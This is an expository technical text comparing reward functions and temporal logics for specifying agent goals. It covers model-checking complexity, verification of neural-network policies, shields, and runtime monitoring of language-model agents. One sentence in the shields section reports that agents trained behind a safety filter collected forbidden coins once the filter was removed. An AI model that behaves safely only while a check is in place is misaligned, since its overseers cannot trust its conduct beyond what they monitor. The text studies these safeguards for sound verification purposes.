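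| prefers one of two routes that differ only at the start | LTL, reward machines | Limit-average reward |
| puts "never enter" above any chance of entering at each step, however small, and treats all such chances alike | LTL, limit-average reward | Reward machines |

LTL is limited because it has only two truth values. If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, each policy produces a single run, which satisfies a formula with probability 1 or 0, so at least two of any three such policies tie. Limit-average reward has trouble distinguishing policies that differ only early on, because rewards from the first hundred steps don't affect an average over infinitely many.

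Reward machines fail for a subtler reason. A tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the discounted total, even when the reward has a finite memory, but it can change the probability of satisfying a formula from 1 to 0. Suppose that at each step the robot enters a forbidden room with probability α, and that it stays there once it has entered. The probability of satisfying "never enter the room" is 1 if α = 0, but 0 for any α above zero, since the robot is then certain to enter eventually. If the robot earns 1 point for each step it starts outside the room and γ = 0.9, its expected discounted total is 10 points when α = 0 and about 9.91 when α = 0.001.

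It is doubtful that this gives LTL much of an advantage. Few hospitals would consider a robot that errs once in a thousand steps as bad as one that errs immediately. Adding a time limit to the formula removes the jump. With α = 0.001, the probability of staying out for 200 steps is about 0.82.

The assumption of stationary policies matters too, because the best policy for an LTL formula often needs memory. Subramani and colleagues note that every result showing one formalism cannot express another still holds when policies may depend on history, but some of the positive results fail. They also leave open how hard each kind of objective is to optimise, though they suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ordering, which can express everything below them, is tractable in general.

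### Counting parcels

Suppose the robot delivers parcels, *drop* is true at each step when it hands one over, and the hospital wants as many deliveries per shift as possible. LTL can count deliveries up to a fixed number. For instance, F(drop ∧ X F drop) is true when there are at least two. But the limit on LTL means that no single formula ranks policies by their expected number of deliveries.

If three routes always deliver one, two and three parcels respectively, a formula can only sort them into two groups, so it cannot rank all three. When chance is involved, a formula may also get the order wrong. Suppose policy A always delivers 3 parcels, while policy B delivers 10 with probability 0.5 and none otherwise. B delivers more on average, 5 parcels against 3, but the formula for "at least three" is satisfied with probability 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so it ranks A higher. The formula for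 "at least four" ranks B higher, but it does not distinguish A from a policy that never delivers.

The expected number does equal a sum of satisfaction probabilities:

E[number of parcels] = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …

For policy B, this sum is ten terms of 0.5, or 5 in total. A designer could therefore maximise the sum over a series of LTL formulas, but that is the same as giving one point for each formula that comes true. A reward of 1 per parcel, added up over the shift, does this directly.

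### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004), which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. A, B and C below are such distributions, and a mixture of two of them means choosing between them by tossing a weighted coin.

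1. **Completeness.** For any A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when it remains so after both are mixed with the same C in the same proportions.
4. **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
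5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same transition t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences that satisfy them have a utility function u, and the designer prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward r exists exactly when the fifth holds as well. The utility of a history that begins with the transition t and continues with h is then

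u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here the discount factor γ(t) may vary between transitions, whereas Subramani and colleagues assume a constant discount. This matters for safety because, if γ(t) can be 1, a designer can give the robot an undiscounted reward of −1 for its first collision, with no other rewards, and end the run there. The expected total reward is then minus the probability of ever colliding.

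The axioms show what is unusual about each of the goals above. The corridor task violates the fifth, under which an earlier step can shrink a preference but not reverse it. In this task, coming back by the west corridor is better than coming back by the east one if the agent went out by the east, but worse if it went out by the west.

Strict priorities violate continuity. Let A be a hot meal without a collision, B a cold meal without a collision, and C a collision. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority, every mixture of A and C that leaves any chance of a collision is worse than B, and A by itself is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that without this axiom, rewards become lists of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. Optimal policies still keep many of the convenient properties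 they have when the reward is a single number.

A defender of reward functions can reply that strict priorities are a mistake. A robot risks a collision whenever it leaves its dock, so a designer who lets it work has in effect accepted a trade-off between collisions and meals.

The reply is also quite strong for goals that limit a probability. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the chance of a collision is at most 5% a day. A cautious policy delivers 1 parcel with no risk, and a hasty one delivers 10 with an 8% risk, so the hospital prefers the cautious policy. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot works or stays in its dock. The hasty policy's risk falls to 4%, so the hospital now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. It also seems unreasonable, because the robot is no safer on the days when it works. Bowling and colleagues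 use an example of the same form against constrained objectives in general.

Completeness is easier to doubt. A hospital may have no settled view on how much delay it would accept to avoid a small loss of patients' privacy, which is different from being indifferent between the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward function can only encode goals without such incomparable values, and urges designers to know what they give up when they write a reward function.

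Maximising the probability of satisfying an LTL formula is a form of expected utility maximisation, where a run has utility 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Choosing LTL over a Markovian reward is therefore consistent with the usual theory of rational choice. LTL adds the ability to judge infinite runs and to let the past change what counts as good now. Modal tasks depart further from the theory, because they can rank the same histories differently in different environments, while the theory's axioms apply only to preferences about histories.

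### Adding history to the state

Advocates of reward can solve the corridor problem by adding one bit of memory to the state, as Littman and colleagues did to repair their penalty for bad states. If the state records which corridor the robot used last, the designer can give it 1 point whenever it uses the other one. This reward is Markovian in the enlarged state.

Adding information to the state can also capture some kinds of caution. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 points with equal probability, then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. Its designer values the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. Always taking the point gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking it only after a 0 always gives a total of 1, which is better if λ is above 2. The agent can do this only if its state records the first result. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar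 example and note that adding the missing information to the state solves the problem.

In fact, the first four axioms alone guarantee a reward if it may depend on history. For a transition t after a history h, pay the amount by which t raises the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that this reward generally requires a complete memory of the history. Four atomic propositions give 16 possible labels at each step, and more than a trillion possible label sequences after ten steps. A learner that treated each sequence as a separate state would hardly ever see the same state twice.

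A small memory is often enough. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a monitor, an automaton that reads the run and tracks the relevant facts. The enlarged state pairs the monitor's state with the environment's state, and the paper proves that some policy that depends only on this pair is optimal for the original history-dependent objective. A building with 1,000 locations and a monitor with 8 states give 8,000 pairs, which is manageable.

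Someone still has to work out what to remember. For the corridors it is one bit, whether the agent last went east, which can be read from G(east ↔ X ¬east). With a long list of requirements, the necessary memory is much harder to identify, and it is convenient to derive it from a formula. The agent must also be able to use that memory when it acts, or it cannot tell which corridor will earn the point. Remembering the past does not help with modal tasks, since a robot that remembers its whole journey to the ward may still not know whether the door opens from the inside.

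*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that expressive power is only one consideration for a language of goals, and that the history of rewards has more to do with what they make easy to compute than with what they can express. A Markovian reward gives a learning algorithm a number after every step, whereas the formula F delivered gives it nothing to learn from until a delivery happens.

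## What does it cost to check a known system against a formula?

Model checking works on a finite system whose states and transitions someone has written down. Depending on the logic, checking a formula ranges from a task that takes a few passes over the system to one that no algorithm can solve in general.

Here is a small version of the delivery robot's world, starting in state 0:

| State | Situation | True propositions | Next states |
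|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot loads a meal in the kitchen | clean | 1, 3 |
| 1 | It has just spilled soup | spill | 2 |
| 2 | The soup is still on the floor | (none) | 2, 3 |
| 3 | The floor is clean and the meal is on the ward | clean, delivered | 0 |

### Labelling states for CTL

A CTL checker starts with the smallest parts of the formula and marks the states where each part is true. For EX φ, it marks every state with a next state where φ holds. For E[φ U ψ], it marks the states where ψ holds and works backwards along the transitions, adding states where φ holds, until it finds no more. For EG φ, it removes the states where φ fails, looks for cycles among the rest, and marks every remaining state that can reach a cycle.

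The requirement that every path after any spill leads to a clean floor is written AG(spill → AF clean). In the basic operators, this is ¬EF(spill ∧ EG ¬clean).

1. ¬clean holds at states 1 and 2.
2. EG ¬clean holds at both, because state 2 has a loop to itself and state 1 leads to it.
3. spill ∧ EG ¬clean holds only at state 1.
4. EF(spill ∧ EG ¬clean) holds everywhere, because every state can reach state 1.
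5. The negation therefore holds nowhere, and the requirement fails.

The weaker formula AG EF clean is true, since every state has a path to a clean floor. The robot can always mop, but it may never do so.

Checking each part of the formula takes about one pass over the graph, so Clarke and colleagues gave a running time linear in the size of both the formula and the system. For a graph with a million states and transitions and a formula with ten parts, that is roughly ten million elementary steps. They also adapted the method to fairness conditions, which exclude unrealistic paths. If the designer counts only paths that visit state 3 infinitely often, the robot can no longer put off mopping forever, and AG(spill → AF clean) becomes true.

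### Searching for a bad run in LTL

An LTL formula can be true of one trace from a state and false of another, so marking states is not enough. The standard method, from *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986), relies on the fact that every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The checker uses such an automaton to search for a run that violates the formula.

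The checker negates the formula. The robot's spill clause, G(spill → F clean), becomes F(spill ∧ G ¬clean), which describes the bad runs, where a spill happens and the floor is never clean from then on.

**Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton.** This is a finite automaton that reads an infinite trace one label at a time. It accepts the trace if some sequence of its moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough here, a starting state *a* and an accepting state *b*:

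- In *a*, the automaton can read any label and stay in *a*.
- In *a*, it can also move to *b* if the label contains *spill* but not *clean*.
- In *b*, it can stay in *b* if the label does not contain *clean*. Otherwise it has no move.

The product of the system and the automaton has one state for each pair of a system state and an automaton state, such as (0, a), which gives 4 × 2 = 8 states. In each step of the product, the system takes a transition while the automaton reads the label of the state the system is leaving.

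**Search for an accepting cycle.** A bad run exists exactly when the starting pair can reach a cycle that contains *b*. In this product it can:

(0, a) → (1, a) → (2, b) → (2, b) → …

In this counterexample, the robot leaves the kitchen, spills the soup and never mops, so a designer can see what to fix. If the robot must mop at once, so that state 2 leads only to state 3, the path goes from (2, b) to (3, b) and stops, because the label of state 3 contains *clean*. The product then has no accepting cycle, so every run satisfies the formula.

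The lecture notes *Linear-Time Temporal Logic* explain that the formula is negated because all of the system's runs satisfy it exactly when the system and the negation have no trace in common. Negating the formula before building the automaton adds one symbol, whereas building the automaton first and then complementing it can make it exponentially larger.

The translation can also take a lot of computation. In the usual construction, each automaton state stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A formula with 20 subformulas can have about a million such sets. The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, so the total time is linear in the size of the system and exponential in the size of the formula. Since specifications are usually short and systems are large, this is often practical.

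LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. LTL checking belongs to this class because an algorithm can explore the product without storing it. "Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into LTL checking.

Restricting which temporal operators a formula may use can make checking easier. In *The tractability of LTL model-checking*, Vollmer attributes a classification by operator to Sistla, Clarke and Markey. Deciding whether a system has a path that satisfies the formula is still PSPACE-complete with U alone, or with G and X together. It is NP-complete with only F, only G or only X, so a correct "yes" is easy to confirm but may be hard to find.

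A list of "eventually" requirements is already hard. Suppose the robot passes n forks, going left or right at each and never turning back, and m nurses are waiting, each at up to three places along the branches. Some route meets every nurse if some path satisfies

F nurse₁ ∧ F nurse₂ ∧ … ∧ F nurseₘ.

This problem has the same structure as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. Here, each fork represents a variable, with left for true and right for false, and each nurse represents a clause and is stationed on the branches that satisfy it. Forty forks give about 1.1 trillion routes.

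### When chance or an opponent also moves

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the designer wants to know whether some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, or the highest probability a policy can achieve. The Büchi automaton from the previous method may give the wrong answer here. For example, the formula X heads ∨ X ¬heads is true of every trace, but the automaton may have to choose one side of the "or" on its first move, before a fair coin lands. Either choice is right only half the time, so the product gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

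One remedy is a deterministic automaton, which has a single move for each label from any given state and so never requires a choice before the later labels are known. It must track at least the set of states that the original automaton could be in. If the original has 32 states, there are 2³² such sets, or about 4.3 billion. There are now two exponential increases in size, one from translating the formula into the first automaton and one from making that automaton deterministic. Automata that are deterministic only from some point on are often smaller, but in the worst case their size is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

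Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that checking LTL formulas on MDPs is 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the input size and p is a polynomial. The time needed is doubly exponential in the length of the formula but polynomial in the size of the MDP. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which can be checked in time singly exponential in the length of the formula.

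Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent instead of assigning probabilities to its behaviour. The algorithm has to construct a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, or report that none exists. For example, no controller can satisfy G(wave ↔ X bell) if visitors ring the bell, because the robot would have to wave exactly one step before each ring. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

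Engineers often avoid this cost by using a fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Besides starting conditions and rules for single steps, its formulas have the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

A GR(1) specification requires the controller to keep making each goal gⱼ true if the environment keeps making each assumption aᵢ true. For example, G F door_open → G F delivered requires the robot to keep delivering if the ward door keeps opening. The spill clause also fits this form if the state includes a bit for "a spill is waiting", since it can then be written as G F ¬waiting. Synthesis for GR(1) takes time polynomial in the number of states.

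### Abilities and comparisons between runs

A checker for alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) marks states much like one for CTL, except in the backward step. For ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, it marks a state if the operator has an action that leads to a marked state whatever the robot does. The running time is again linear in the size of the graph and the length of the formula, but the graph can be very large. Ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, so a single state can have more than a million transitions.

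This method assumes that the agents see the full state. If they see only part of it but remember all their observations, no algorithm works in general. The difficulty arises when two or more agents with different observations must coordinate, because there is no limit on how much history a winning plan might need.

The computation needed to check a HyperLTL formula depends on its quantifiers. For observational determinism (∀π ∀π′), a checker can search for one pair of runs that violates the property, and a system with 1,000 states gives a million pairs of states. For generalized noninterference (∀π ∀π′ ∃π″), a pair violates the property only if no third run matches it. To search for such pairs, the checker has to build an automaton that accepts exactly what another automaton rejects, and the new one can be exponentially larger. Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential.

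| Problem | Time in the system's graph | Time in the formula | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | Linear | Linear | P-complete |
| LTL | Linear | Exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL on an MDP | Polynomial | Doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL synthesis | No system given | Doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, full information | Linear | Linear | P-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information and full memory | No algorithm | No algorithm | Undecidable |
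| HyperLTL, no switch of quantifier | Polynomial | Exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, one switch | Exponential | Doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |

P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. EXPSPACE is like PSPACE, but with an exponential amount of memory.

### State explosion

A check that takes time linear in the size of the system's graph can still be slow, because the graph can be enormous. Suppose a model of a hospital has 40 Boolean variables, one for whether each door is open. These have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, even before the model includes the robot's position. Storing one bit for each combination takes 137 gigabytes, and a checker that visits a million states a second needs almost 13 days to visit them all. With ten more doors, it needs about 36 years.

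A designer can describe these doors in a page of rules, but the graph is exponentially larger than that description. CTL and LTL checking are both PSPACE-complete in the length of the description, so CTL's advantage matters less than it appears to from the table.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long report in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that the earliest checkers could handle only a few thousand states, but that the manageable size grew dramatically within a few years. For comparison, 12 Boolean variables produce about 4,000 states.

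Much of that growth came from symbolic model checking, which represents sets of states as formulas. For example, the formula "door 7 is open" describes half of the 1.1 trillion states with one variable. The checker can run the CTL marking procedure on these formulas, usually stored as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed decision trees that share repeated parts. This works well when the sets have a regular structure, but for some functions, such as the middle bit of a product of two numbers, the diagrams are exponentially large.

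Abstraction makes the system smaller before the check. For example, the designer might group 1,000 locations into kitchen, corridor and ward. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994) develops this approach. The simplified system has every run of the original and usually some extra ones. If all of its runs satisfy an LTL formula, so do all the real ones. If one violates the formula, it may be an extra run that the robot could never produce, in which case the designer has to refine the grouping and try again. This reasoning fails for AG EF start. If the ward contains one room that locks behind the robot, grouping it with the other rooms adds a way back that does not exist, and the formula may be true of the simplified system but false of the original.

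Bounded model checking looks only for violations within k steps. It encodes "there is a bad run of length k" as a formula of propositional logic and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. To find liveness violations, it looks for a run that returns to an earlier state and could repeat forever. This method is good for finding bugs quickly, but finding none within 50 steps does not rule out one at step 51, unless a separate argument shows that 50 steps are enough.

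Merz's *Model Checking* also introduces partial-order reduction, which saves work when the order of events makes no difference. If ten robots on separate floors each make one move, they can move in 3,628,800 possible orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. When the formula does not depend on the order, a checker can follow just one order and visit 11 states.

### Which costs are unavoidable?

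These remedies help with many practical systems, but none of them removes the worst case, and for 2EXPTIME-complete problems nothing can. By the time hierarchy theorem, algorithms with more time can solve strictly more problems, so some problems in 2EXPTIME have no single-exponential algorithm. Every problem in 2EXPTIME translates efficiently into LTL synthesis, so LTL synthesis has no single-exponential algorithm either. This lower bound is unconditional, as are those for EXPSPACE-complete and undecidable problems, though particular formulas may still be easy.

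No such proof shows that LTL model checking needs exponential time. PSPACE-completeness shows only that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Nearly all researchers believe that this is impossible (P ≠ PSPACE), but the lower bounds they have proved are much weaker. Ryan Williams's *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) shows that some problems solvable in linear space need almost quadratic time on the standard machine model, where earlier bounds were about n log n. Proving P ≠ PSPACE requires showing that some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-time algorithm at all.

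To estimate costs more finely, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(εn). In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

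2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make ETH false. This does not change the difficulty column of the table, because completeness results show that one problem translates into another, and their proofs do not assume ETH. P versus NP and P versus PSPACE are also still open.

Lower bounds that did assume ETH are no longer supported. In the example of the robot's forks, the formula about the nurses is about as long as the list of clauses, so ETH implied that no algorithm could check LTL in time 2^o(ℓ) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the system, where ℓ is the length of the formula and o(ℓ) is anything that grows more slowly than ℓ. But the new algorithms do not speed up LTL checking in general, because the translation goes from 3-SAT to LTL and not the other way.

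Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For every ε > 0, it rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms are consistent with it. They prove that lower bounds obtained by efficient translation from 3-SAT still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For the forks, the bound weakens from ruling out time 2^o(ℓ) to ruling out time 2^(ℓ^0.99), which makes little practical difference to a designer.

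Replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis weakens some verification results a little more. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (Chini, Meyer and Saivasan, 2018) studies whether a leader that communicates with any number of identical helpers through shared memory can reach an unsafe state. Under ETH, no algorithm can decide this in time 2^o(√(L·D)·log(L·D)), where L is the number of leader states and D is the number of possible memory values. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to account for logarithmic factors in an exponent, so at best it could give this bound without the logarithm.

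Other bounds also follow from a second assumption. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a list of wards includes one that the robot has a policy certain to reach. If nothing in the model is random, checking this takes linear time. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2016) show in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* that on an MDP with m transitions and about as many targets, it takes roughly m² steps if the strong form of ETH is true. For a million transitions, that is a trillion steps instead of about a million. The strong form was refuted along with ETH, but the bound also follows from the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, which concerns finding two vectors with no 1 in the same place. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that this conjecture is still open.

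Bounded model checkers depend on SAT solvers, but Anthropic's subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is unlikely to make them faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version overtakes the best older algorithms only at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and no computer could store a formula that large.

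## Can a neural-network policy be checked against a formula?

Model checking starts from an explicit finite model of the system, and a robot that has learned its behaviour rarely comes with one. Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a neural network that turns distances, speeds and angles into motor commands. These measurements are real numbers, so the robot has infinitely many states. The designer could divide each measurement into intervals, but six measurements with 100 intervals each give a trillion combinations. If the network has a memory, the state also includes the memory's contents. Often nobody knows exactly how the environment will respond to each action.

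Falsification, the approach that takes the least computation, searches for a run that violates the formula. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note that falsification is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none. To rule out violations, the designer has to reason about all the network's possible inputs at once.

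### A single pass through the network

Much of this research concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The simplest question about such a network is whether some input in a given range makes an output reach a given value. For example, one might ask whether a robot ever accelerates when an obstacle is less than half a metre away. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this kind of question is NP-complete, even though it concerns a single decision and no environment.

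A "yes" is easy to confirm. Once we know which units are on (passing their sum through) and which are off (outputting 0), the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly find a suitable input if there is one. The difficulty is the number of possible on/off patterns, about 18 billion billion for 64 units.

A short construction shows that the problem is as hard as 3-SAT. Take a 3-SAT instance with n variables and m clauses, and give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. Let it compute

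Σ |xᵢ − ½| + Σ min(1, s_c),

where s_c adds up the three conditions in clause c, counting xᵢ for "xᵢ is true" and 1 − xᵢ for "xᵢ is false". ReLUs can compute both parts, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The output reaches n/2 + m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause contains a condition that holds. Anyone who could always answer the question about the network quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

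### Checking whole runs

A temporal formula concerns many passes through the network, with the environment responding after each. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, check full LTL formulas for one or more agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Their atomic propositions are linear inequalities, such as "the tilt is below 0.1". The environment may be unpredictable, for instance because of wind, but the designer must specify every possible response in piecewise-linear form. ReLU networks are already piecewise linear. The simulators in the experiments contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results apply to the approximated simulators.

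An algorithm can always determine whether a neural-network policy satisfies a formula about a fixed number of steps. Like bounded model checking, it uses one copy of the network's and the environment's equations for each step.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. A recurrent network whose memory holds numbers of unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. If the environment simply returns the network's last action as the next state, the formula "the action eventually exceeds c" can express that the program eventually reaches a certain result, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states, but far too many to list.

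Hosseini and colleagues solve the bounded problem with a fast, rough method and a slow, exact one. Their own small example shows the difference. At each step, a network receives two new inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁),

where z is its memory and starts at 0. The task is to show that z is at most 2 after three steps.

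**Bound propagation** tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1 and z can grow by at most 1 per step. The upper bounds on z after one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3, so the method confirms the requirement for two steps but returns "unknown" for three. The true value of z stays at 0, because y₂ is always at least as large as y₁. Bound propagation misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as if they varied independently.

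**Mixed-integer linear programming** keeps the equations and adds a binary variable for each ReLU, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The solver then finds the true maximum of z, which is 0. This can take exponential time, so Hosseini and colleagues first run bound propagation and use its results to fix as many of these variables as possible. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the variable for the unit that computes y₂ can be fixed at 1.

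For formulas without a time limit, they combine these methods with three kinds of search:

| Search | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all runs for k steps | F φ | G φ |
| Look for a lasso | – | F φ |
| Look for an inductive invariant | G φ | F φ |

A lasso is a run that could repeat forever without φ ever holding, as in bounded model checking, except that the network's memory must repeat too. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If φ holds throughout the set, G φ is true, and if φ fails throughout it, F φ is false. Each search may also return "unknown", and no improvement can eliminate that outcome because the problem is undecidable.

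Hosseini and colleagues proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, taking under 12 seconds per formula. A policy that also had 32 units, but in a single layer, was much harder to check. One check took 41 seconds, another more than two hours, and two reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. The number of units alone is evidently a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

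Their best evidence on scaling comes from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land in wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the formulas require the craft's tilt to be below some angle after a given number of steps. The ranges cover three different angles:

| Steps | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
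| 8 | Over 10,000 s | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | Over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The speed-up at ten steps is a factor of 3.5 to 4, although Hosseini and colleagues describe their speed-up as an order of magnitude. The checking time roughly doubles between eight and ten steps. If it kept doubling every two steps, a check over 50 steps would take at least 13 years. This policy has only a few thousand weights, and each additional unit adds an on/off choice at every step. Exact checks of this kind are therefore practical for small controllers over short periods, and these runtimes give no reason to expect that they will soon become practical for networks with millions of weights.

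### Neural certificates

A certificate is a function on states that satisfies conditions sufficient to prove the formula, so there is no need to follow runs step by step. For G ¬collision, the designer needs a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every collision state, with no step leading from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. For F delivered, it is enough to find a function that is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until delivery. If transitions are random, the function only has to fall by that amount on average.

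Suppose the robot is 40 metres from the ward. At each step it moves one metre forward with probability 0.9 and slips one metre back with probability 0.1. Its distance from the ward falls by 0.8 metres per step on average, so the distance is a certificate. It proves that the robot arrives with probability 1, in at most 50 steps on average.

For complicated systems, such functions are hard to find by hand. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how to train a neural network to be the certificate:

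1. A learner trains the network on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a state where a condition fails. It is usually an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other theories.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to the sample and tries again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

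The learner's bad guesses do no harm, because a certificate is accepted only if the verifier proves it valid. Some versions train the controller together with its certificate, which steers learning towards controllers that are easy to prove correct. If the loop never finds a certificate, however, the designer cannot tell whether the policy is unsafe or a valid certificate is just hard to find.

The verifier needs a complete model of the system. If the real floor is wet and the robot slips back with probability 0.6, its distance from the ward rises by 0.2 metres per step on average, and the certificate proves nothing about the real robot. Abate also mentions a variant that drops the SMT solver and uses the training samples to estimate how likely the certificate is to fail. This works for systems that can only be simulated or observed, but the guarantee is statistical.

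### Shields

A shield is a program between the policy and the motors that replaces unsafe actions, so the network itself does not have to be analysed. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer writes a safety formula and a model of the environment, and an algorithm treats the two as a game, much as in synthesis. It marks every state from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are sure to lead to marked states.

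The shield has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the robot can change its speed by at most one at each step, and is moving at three cells per step with two free cells before a wall. If it brakes, it moves two cells and ends up next to the wall, still at speed two. At the next step it can slow only to speed one, so it hits the wall. Stopping from speed three takes three free cells, so the shield has to prevent the robot from reaching that speed with fewer than three free cells ahead.

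The model for a shield can be much simpler than a full simulator, and here it contains only speeds and distances, with no probabilities. But it has to include everything the environment might do. If the model omits the longer braking time on a wet floor, the shield will allow speeds from which the robot cannot stop. A safety shield also does not make the robot deliver meals. The policy may also depend on the shield. For instance, the agents that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained behind a filter collected forbidden coins as soon as the filter was gone.

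### Watching what a language-model agent does

These methods are hard to apply to an agent that runs on a large language model. The network can have billions of weights, and the environment includes websites, databases and people, for which nobody has a transition function. Much of the work on such agents has therefore turned to runtime monitoring, which checks the formula against the actual run while it happens. A monitor needs no model of the network or the environment, but it gives no guarantee about runs that have not happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and judges monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents, with guarantees that cover only single steps or short periods.

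Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund $50 for order 5513". Each call is one step of the trace. The labelling function is more reliable for these agents than for a robot with a camera, because an ordinary program can read the refund and its amount directly from the call.

What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run depends on the formula. A finite beginning of a trace is a bad prefix if no continuation satisfies the formula, and a good prefix if every continuation does:

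| Formula | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | Those with a collision | None |
| F delivered | None | Those with a delivery |
| ¬refund U approved | Those with a refund and no earlier or simultaneous approval | Those with an approval and no earlier refund |
| G F recharge | None | None |

Because "eventually" formulas such as F delivered have no bad prefixes, a monitor cannot refute them while the run continues.

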